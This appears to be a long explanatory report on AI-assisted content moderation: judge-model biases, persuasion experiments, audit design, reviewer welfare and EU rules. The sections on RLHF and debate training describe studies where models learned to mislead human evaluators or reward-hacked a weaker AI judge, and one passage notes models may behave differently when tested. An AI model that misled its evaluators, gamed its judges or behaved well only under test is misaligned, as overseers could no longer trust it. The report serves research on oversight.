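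All seven models that Yue and Vance tested, from six developers, flagged too many comments containing "you". If a platform used a second model to check the first, the second would probably confirm these mistakes. Showing Haiku the comment being replied to didn't solve the problem either.

The error also changes what a platform would conclude about its users. People say "you" more often deep in a thread because they are answering someone. In Haiku's labels, the share of toxic comments rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, but in the human labels it falls slightly. The human raters saw each comment in isolation and often disagreed, so their majority label isn't a perfect standard. Even so, addressing someone seems unlikely to make harmless comments so much more toxic.

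### Do models favour their own answers?

A model might also rate an answer more highly because it wrote the answer, or because a related model did. This is hard to test, since a good model may rate its own answers more highly because they are better.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favor answers from their own family by having different judges compare the same pairs of answers. The judges came from four model families, and no model judged its own answers. Judges from the other three families supported Qwen's answers 54% of the time on average, while the Qwen judge supported them 62% of the time. All four families favored answers from their own family, by 3.4 percentage points for Llama at the low end and 8.4 for Gemma at the high end. Accounting for human ratings of the answers didn't reduce this preference, although the human raters often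 disagreed with one another.

The judges may favor text from their own model family partly because it is more predictable to them. Adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Answer order was a bigger problem than family preference, and swapping the order changed the judge's choice of winner in 55% of comparisons.

Much of what looks like favouritism may be confusion about which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, studied cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. When they replaced the judge's answer with an equally bad one from another model, judges often chose that too. Such errors accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured by the usual method, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

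The remaining preference could still matter for stronger models. On one set of general questions, Qwen models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no preference, but the preference was 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.2 for the 14-billion and 11.9 for the 32-billion. These are old models from one family, so the trend may not continue.

A critic that approves a harmful answer leaves the human reviewer just as uninformed whether it was confused by the question or favoured its own writing. Using a critic from another company addresses favouritism but does much less about confusion if the same questions are hard for both models.

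### Training a model to win approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model that predicts people's ratings. OpenAI trained CriticGPT in much the same way. If raters approve of some wrong answers, a chatbot can learn to give more like them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models, one that answered questions about long texts and one that wrote computer programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model with RLHF, one using a reward model built for the task and the other using a general reward model.

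| | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after training | Judgments that were mistaken, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After training, evaluators approved of the answers more often, though the answers were barely more accurate. The evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' work as on the untrained models', so they hadn't become careless. The trained reading model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence.

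These results became well known, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later found serious problems with the training. The code cut off most of each text, and in about 86–88% of the reading examples, what remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the text, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

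Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, the full texts and a newer Llama model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose. When they cut the texts again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance. Their results undermine the claim that ordinary training produces a model that misleads people. But they repeated only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human evaluations, so the results don't show that people can tell when a model trained to win approval is misleading them.

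Wen and colleagues argued that the missing text was realistic, because people with little time can't check long articles either. That is true of some raters. A rater who sees only a five-line summary of a disturbing conversation is much like a reward model that never saw the text. If the developer trains the chatbot on such ratings, it may learn to produce conversations whose summaries look good. No one has tested this, but the possibility is a reason to be more careful about hiding evidence from people whose judgments are used in training.

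More recent work shows the problem more clearly, though with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve maths problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer correct. The judge soon approved more answers, but fewer of them were right.

The researchers then added a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected the answer. The judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Rewarding only answers that matched the known solution gave 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference:

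(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

The critic could mislead the judge too. In early trials with no limit on length, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, whether or not the answer was wrong. A 150-word limit prevented this but left less room for a good explanation. A critic like CriticGPT could develop the same problem, so developers should check whether its critiques help people judge more accurately, as well as whether people like them.

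### An adviser that argues for the wrong answer

Researchers can measure persuasion directly by assigning an AI adviser a side and seeing how many people it convinces. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues did this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) with 68 Americans and others recruited online, half of whom held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, discussed each with GPT-4o over three rounds, and judged it again. The adviser argued for the correct answer half the time.

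| | Right after the adviser argued for the correct answer | Right after it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People who had been right at first | 89.6% | 49.3% |
| People who had been wrong at first | 74.7% | 18.9% |

When the adviser argued against people who were right, about half of them changed their minds. Overall accuracy was 61.4% before the discussion and 60.0% after it, so the effects of good and bad advice roughly cancelled out.

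In other sessions, where two advisers argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Among people with mainstream views, a correct judgment turned into a wrong one in 8.6% of these sessions, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser.

The size of this advantage depends on how often the single adviser is wrong. From the figures in the table, people were right about 84% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and 37% when it didn't. If a real adviser is right on a share p of the claims, people's accuracy should be roughly:

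37 + 47p

This estimate exceeds the 70% that people achieved with two advisers once p is above about 70%. Above that point, though, people would do even better by copying the adviser. These estimates assume that people would respond the same way to an adviser they knew was usually right, but they may well trust it more.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on unfamiliar scientific topics, with 507 people across several conditions. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. It went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser.

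The improvement with debate is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 and 80 people, and the debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its final score isn't clearly better than guessing or than the single-adviser group's. The gain was measured by comparing each person's two answers, which is a more sensitive test, but people who start unusually low will often improve a little anyway.

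Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while a small Gemma model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that replaced the human judge with a model, to save time or to spare people the harmful material, couldn't assume that debate would also help the model.

These experiments also don't show that two advisers would help a moderator. Both sides in Rahman and colleagues' debates could cite scientific sources, but in a debate about a hateful post, the most relevant evidence is the post itself, and each side might quote it. Arguments for two verdicts also take longer to read, and presenting them made no difference in DeepMind's fact-checking experiment.

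### A false note can outweigh the evidence

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges that can inspect the evidence notice when someone else's verdict is wrong. The judges checked whether AI agents had completed tasks such as fixing software or moving data. They could read the full record of the agent's work, open files, run code and query databases.

The researchers first let each judge decide without a hint, then added a sentence saying that an expert had pre-screened the work and reached the opposite conclusion. This sentence was false when the judge's first verdict was correct. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, it reversed up to 40% of the correct verdicts.

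In one case, the agent had to move 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but still failed the agent because the expert had supposedly found something missing. The two Claude models followed this pattern in 67–75% of their harmful reversals, investigating properly and reaching the right conclusion before deferring to the note. The smaller models more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence.

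Some verdicts might have changed on a second attempt even without a note, though the researchers reduced this risk by taking the majority verdict from three attempts each time. The note was also unusually confident, but even a remark from someone who admitted having "only skimmed" the work reversed about one correct verdict in ten.

An instruction not to trust earlier reviews cut harmful reversals for one Claude model from 18% to 5%. But it also reduced the share of wrong first verdicts that the judge corrected, from 30% to 12%, even though the note was true in those cases.

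Brown and colleagues didn't test people, so we can't infer from their figures how often a false pre-label would mislead a moderator. Language models are trained to give weight to statements in their instructions, whereas a person who had just counted 200 rows might ignore the note. Snapchat's moderators, for instance, stayed accurate when highlights were wrong. But an employee may have reasons to defer that a model doesn't, such as a manager who asks why they overruled the expert.

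The study does show that access to the evidence doesn't guarantee an independent verdict. Suppose a cheap model labels a post "harassment", and a stronger model reads the post together with that label and agrees. A human reviewer who sees both conclusions would see two models agree, but the second may have repeated the first one's label. A platform can prevent this by hiding the first label from the second model.

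### What happens when assisted labels retrain the model

Influence can also build up over time if a platform trains its model on labels that reviewers chose with the model's help. Suppose reviewers judging alone would call 30% of items harmful, while the model calls 20% harmful. When reviewers see the model's labels, their verdicts move 60% of the way towards the model:

30 − 0.6 × (30 − 20) = 24%

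The platform retrains the model on these labels, so the model now flags 24% of items as harmful. In the next round, reviewers who see its pre-labels judge 26.4% harmful, and retraining moves the model to that rate. Each round closes 40% of the remaining gap, so the pre-labels slow the model's return to 30% but don't prevent it.

This works only if the reviewers' own standard stays at 30%. Suppose that after seeing thousands of the model's labels, they also start judging differently when they work alone, and their standard moves a fifth of the way towards the model's in each round.

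| | Model, if reviewers' standard holds | Model, if their standard moves | Reviewers' own standard, if it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| After one round | 24% | 24% | 28% |
| After two rounds | 26.4% | 25.6% | 27.2% |
| After three rounds | 27.8% | 26.2% | 26.9% |
| Eventually | 30% | 26.7% | 26.7% |

The model and the reviewers have now converged on labeling about 26.7% of items harmful. Of every 1,000 items, 33 that reviewers would once have called harmful are no longer labeled that way. The reviewers' agreement with the model has improved in every round, so the platform may think the training is going well. Even asking reviewers to judge items without the model's labels wouldn't reveal the change unless the platform had kept their earlier judgments for comparison.

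In general, if labels move a share a of the way towards the model and reviewers' own standard moves a share d, the reviewers end up giving away this much of the original gap:

d ÷ (d + 1 − a)

In this example, that fraction is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or a third. If assisted labels moved 90% of the way towards the model's, the fraction would be two-thirds, and both would settle at 23.3%. When reviewers follow the model's labels more closely, the model learns less from them and their own standard has more time to drift.

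This example is invented, and real platforms also rewrite their rules, hire new reviewers and train models on other data. The first half of the loop has good support, since Schroeder and colleagues found that people's labels moved sharply towards the suggestions they saw. There is much less evidence that people's own standards change. The reviewers may have been too strict at the start, in which case moving towards the model would be an improvement. But the platform couldn't tell from the rising agreement whether the reviewers or the model had been right.

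### Human reviewers share biases too

A defender of AI review could reply that human reviewers are hardly independent of one another either. Moderators often have the same training, follow the same rules and come from similar backgrounds. If they all mistake a dialect for rudeness, a majority vote will repeat the mistake.

This has some merit, and models may even have learned some of their biases from people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of three models with those of people on a public forecasting site. Before ChatGPT's release, people tended to be wrong on the same topics and in the same direction as the models later were. But the comparison covered only five broad topics, so the resemblance could be due to chance.

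The difference is that people seem to vary more. Across 568 questions, the errors of the three models had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. When n judges' errors have an average correlation r, averaging their estimates reduces random error as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

At a correlation of 0.2, five people are equivalent to about 2.8 independent judges. At 0.77, five models are equivalent to about 1.2, so the last four add very little.

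The real gap may be smaller, because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions, and because an event that surprises everyone will make everyone's errors look alike. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced the human forecasters after ChatGPT's release. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and these forecasters were much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to follow the models.

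The "you" comments show the same difference in content moderation. Individual raters were also more likely to flag harmless comments that addressed someone, but the rate rose only from 6% to 10%, and the other raters usually outvoted them. Neither a larger team from the same background nor a model trained on that team's labels would help with the dialect that every moderator misreads. The platform would need reviewers who speak the dialect and would have to let them judge the posts before seeing anyone else's verdict.

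## How can reviewers be spared while their judgments are still tested?

Getting people's judgments before they see anyone else's verdict is one step in a procedure that could spare reviewers most of the harmful material and still reveal mistakes. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, but each step has some evidence or arithmetic behind it:

1. The model settles the posts it is confident about and sends the rest to reviewers without a verdict.
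2. The reviewer records a first judgment and can open the original at any time.
3. A critic separate from the first model then comments, and the reviewer can change the judgment. The platform keeps both answers.
4. Posts with known answers appear in the queue from time to time.
5. People judge an audit sample, drawn at random from all posts, including those the model settled alone. They see no model help.
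6. The platform repeats the tests when its reviewers, rules or models change.

### Judging before seeing the advice

"Cognitive forcing" means making people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own judgment first, delaying the advice, or showing it only on request. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two ordinary kinds of AI explanation in an experiment with 199 people. Forcing reduced over-reliance, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average.

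Later papers give reasons for caution. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that forcing also made people in that experiment less likely to accept correct advice, which cancelled out the gain. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. That task is arguably closer than most laboratory tasks to deciding whether a threat is serious.

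A recent experiment looks much more favourable. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people two well-known puzzles that most people are inclined to answer wrongly. People without AI got 33% right, and people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%. A third group answered alone first and could then consult ChatGPT, and their score rose from 38% to 67%.

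However, ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so anyone who consulted it more was likely to do better. People in the third group used an average of 1.33 prompts each, compared with 0.63 in the group that had ChatGPT from the start. The 41 people in that group used only 26 prompts in total, so at least 15 never asked it anything. Judging first apparently made people more interested in the advice, but the experiment didn't test whether judging first would help them reject bad advice.

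Asking reviewers to judge before they see the AI's advice may not take much longer. Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) found in *Who Goes First?* that asking for a provisional decision did not lengthen the time people spent reading medical images, though those who gave one rated the AI's advice as less useful. Even so, if recording a first answer took two seconds, a moderator who judges 1,000 posts a day would lose 33 minutes. Reviewers' frustration may be a bigger problem than the time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective forcing designs frustrating or cumbersome. A platform could limit both problems by asking for a first answer only on severe posts and a random share of the others.

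I think the better reason to ask for a first judgment is that it records what the reviewer thought before seeing the AI's critique. If the platform later establishes the right answer, it can count how often the critique turned a wrong judgment into a right one and how often it did the reverse. Reviewers who know they will get a critique may put less effort into their first answer, so the platform should sometimes withhold it.

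When reviewers judge a post before reading the AI's critique, the critique can do less to protect them, because they have already looked at the post. Covering the post with a blur that reviewers can remove would at least let them decide how much to see.

### Why not let the person and the model vote separately?

A platform could avoid showing reviewers an AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a rule under which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides without AI help. In simulations using more than 41,000 existing human judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, this rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice.

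When the AI was wrong, which is when oversight matters most, separate voting was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice and 17 points less accurate than having people work alone. Cases that fool the AI often fool people too, and if the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody else reviews the case.

When the AI was right, separate voting was 10.4 points more accurate than advice. The two methods are therefore equally accurate when the AI is right this often:

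11.9 ÷ (10.4 + 11.9) ≈ 53%

The AI was right 77% of the time in these datasets, but a filter sends people the posts the AI is unsure about, and its accuracy on those could be close to 53%.

Each disagreement also exposes a second person to the item. The simulated rule required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. If those rates held for the 400 harmful posts in the earlier example, people would view them between 490 and 600 times in total.

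### Keeping the original and choosing a critic

Reviewers need the original post because a summary can miss coded language. *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, a submission to Meta's Oversight Board by CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video that celebrates the Holocaust with the text "6 million" and a juice-box emoji. The emoji is code for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. A model would probably flag that video because it shows Hitler dancing at Auschwitz. But if someone posted the same text and emoji under a family photo, a summary might describe it as a comment about juice.

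Reviewers will open originals only if they have time, so the platform should set quotas that leave them time to do so. The platform should also record how often reviewers open originals, both to measure exposure and to find out whether they are deciding from summaries alone.

The critic should not see the first model's verdict, in case it defers to that model. Even a critic from another company could make the same mistakes as the first model. The platform can check for this by giving the critic 50 posts that the first model misjudged. If the critic also misjudges 30 of them, it will often fail to alert reviewers when the first model is wrong.

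### Mixing in posts with known answers

Test items are posts that several people have already judged without AI help. The most useful ones are posts the model got wrong, shown with the critique a reviewer would normally see. They should include harmful posts in which the critic found nothing wrong, since the experiment with Snapchat's moderators left out that kind of mistake. The reviewer's answer to a test item shouldn't affect a real user.

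Harmless posts that the model wrongly flagged can reveal false alarms without adding harmful material. Testing recall requires harmful posts, but some can be ones the reviewer would have seen anyway. The platform can withhold the critique on a random tenth of the live queue and compare judgments made with and without it. This doesn't add to the reviewer's exposure, but other people will have to look at some of the posts to settle the right answers.

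Managers should be careful about judging individuals on these tests. Someone who catches 90% of harmful posts in the long run will catch 16 or fewer out of 20 about 13% of the time.

### What an audit costs in exposure

In the earlier example, a platform received 100,000 posts. The model cleared 93,200 that no reviewer saw, 100 of them harmful, and removed 1,550, 50 of them harmless. Finding about ten mistakes of each kind by random sampling takes more work for the cleared posts but exposes reviewers to more harmful material for the removed ones. Reviewers would need to check about 9,320 cleared posts, about ten of them harmful, and about 310 removed posts, about 300 of them harmful.

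| | Posts the model cleared | Posts the model removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes among them | 100 of 93,200 | 50 of 1,550 |
| Checks needed to find about ten | 9,300 | 300 |
| Harmful posts people see | 10 | 290 |
| Time at 20 seconds a post | 52 hours | Under 2 hours |

Reviewers can check for wrongful removals quickly, but they see about 29 harmful posts for each mistake they find. Checking for missed violations is tedious but mostly harmless to them.

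Together the two audits would add 300 harmful posts to the 400 that reviewers already see, so the filter would reduce exposure by 65% instead of 80%. But the precision of an audit depends mainly on the number of checks, not on the size of the platform. If the 100,000 posts are one day's traffic and the platform spreads the same number of checks over 30 days, reviewers see only ten more harmful posts a day.

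Even ten mistakes give only a rough estimate of how many harmful posts the model missed. If auditors find ten among 9,300 cleared posts, the 95% confidence interval for the total missed runs from about 50 to 180. A small audit can be falsely reassuring. Auditors who check just 300 cleared posts have a 72% chance of finding no harmful ones, yet that result would be compatible with as many as 930 missed posts.

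The critic can make the search more efficient. Suppose it picks out 2,000 suspicious posts from those the model cleared, and these include 60 of the 100 harmful ones. If reviewers checked a random 200 of the 2,000, they would find about six harmful posts, each representing ten. The platform would still need to sample the other 91,200 cleared posts at random, because they would include posts with slang that neither model understands.

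Auditors can also check removed posts with less exposure to harmful material. They can stop watching a video as soon as the violation is clear. If a post is an exact copy of an image that people have already judged, a digital fingerprint can confirm the match without anyone looking again. But auditors shouldn't rely on a summary by the model that removed the post, since the summary could repeat the mistake they are looking for.

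### How many harmful posts does a test need?

A platform that introduces a new tool will want to know whether reviewers now miss more. Suppose their recall was 90% and the platform wants to detect a fall to 85%. The standard formula for the number of harmful posts in each group, with and without the tool, is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15] ÷ (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. People therefore have to make about 1,360 judgments of harmful posts in total. Detecting a fall to 80% takes about 200 per group, so a platform has to decide how small a fall is worth detecting, given that smaller falls require more exposure. The formula assumes that judgments are independent. If some reviewers are much better than others, the test will need more posts or a design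 that compares each reviewer with themselves.

Measuring recall where the model is wrong requires an even larger random sample. If the model misjudges one in five of the harmful posts that people see, the sample would need 3,400 harmful posts per group to include 680 such mistakes. If test items were chosen from the model's known mistakes, 680 per group would be enough. But these items can't be used to measure how often new kinds of mistakes occur, so they don't replace the audit.

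A good test result also goes out of date. Practice can erase the benefit of AI help, as it did in DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, and a new model may make different mistakes. The platform should retest after each major update, and perhaps once or twice a year in any case. It should also keep a set of judgments that reviewers made before they had any AI help, to check whether their own standards have changed.

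Testing a model before release can't replace checks on real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real-world use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This matters most when reviewers judge an AI system's own conversations, because a chatbot that behaves well for red teamers may behave differently with users. The audit should therefore include real transcripts, as far as users' privacy allows.

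### Who should look at the audit sample?

If a platform skips the audit, users will come across the 100 harmful posts that the model missed, and 50 people will lose posts that broke no rule. But that doesn't justify giving all the unpleasant checks to a few auditors. Almost 97% of the removed posts are harmful, so someone who checked 300 of them in a row would see little else.

If 30 reviewers share the checks, each sees about ten harmful posts. Mixing these posts into ordinary queues could also make the audit more accurate, because someone who knows that nearly every post is a violation may approve removals too readily. Reviewers should then see no sign that the model has already removed the post.

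Audit posts and test items should count towards a daily limit on harmful material. Research hasn't established a safe number, so any limit is a precaution. Regular breaks are sensible too.

Reviewers should also be able to decline particular kinds of material, such as cruelty to animals, without losing pay or shifts, since having little control over the work may itself be harmful. But people who volunteer for the worst material may judge differently from those who decline it. The platform can check this by giving both groups the same milder test items.

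Counselling should take place during paid hours, and confidentiality agreements shouldn't keep reviewers from speaking openly to a therapist. An employer should also measure reviewers' wellbeing before they start the job and at intervals afterwards, because otherwise it can't know whether the lower exposure has helped. Managers shouldn't see individual results.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires staff to supervise platforms' decisions on users' complaints about moderation, but it doesn't require a person to check every moderation decision. Users have six months to complain, free of charge, about a removal or a platform's refusal to act on a report. Under Article 20(6), reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, platforms may not decide these complaints "solely on the basis of automated means". The act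 has applied in full since 17 February 2024, though this duty doesn't cover most small businesses.

This rule protects only people who complain, and "supervision" could mean anything from rereading each post to overseeing a system that handles thousands of them. Enforcement is also uncertain. The European Parliament question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* asks the Commission how it enforces the rule and cites a report that proceedings often remained undecided for more than 90 or 180 days.

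Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output. The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

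Article 14 generally won't apply to ordinary content moderation, which isn't on the list of high-risk uses. But the list does include AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so Article 14 could apply to a system that scores moderators' performance.

### What should companies publish?

The Digital Services Act already requires companies to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Since July 2025, the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) has required them to use a common template and include accuracy, precision and recall. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break the figures down by language. Other services report once a year, and most small businesses are exempt. Companies must also describe the support they give moderators.

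The first reports show why accuracy alone is a poor measure. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from eight large platforms, including these four.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
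| YouTube, excluding adverts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

If YouTube's three figures describe the same set of posts, about 1.1% of those posts broke the rules, and the system caught about one or two in every thousand violations. A system that removed nothing would have been just as accurate. YouTube may have calculated recall in an unusual way, and it may catch violations by other means. The platforms choose their own methods, so they can't be ranked from the table. Several also didn't follow the template. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead of language, and Pinterest provided no such breakdown.

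The template makes the accuracy of human reviewers optional. A company can therefore meet its reporting duties without revealing whether its reviewers catch the model's mistakes. It would be more useful to publish:

- reviewers' accuracy where the model was right and where it was wrong, both with and without its help;
- how often the critic changed a right judgment to a wrong one, and the reverse;
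- estimates of missed violations and wrongful removals from an audit sample, with their margins of error;
- the number of harmful items each reviewer sees per shift, including tests and audits, for contractors as well as employees.

Companies should break down the accuracy figures by language and type of violation where the samples are large enough. They should also say who decided the right answers and whether those people had seen the model's verdict, since seeing it can inflate the model's measured accuracy.
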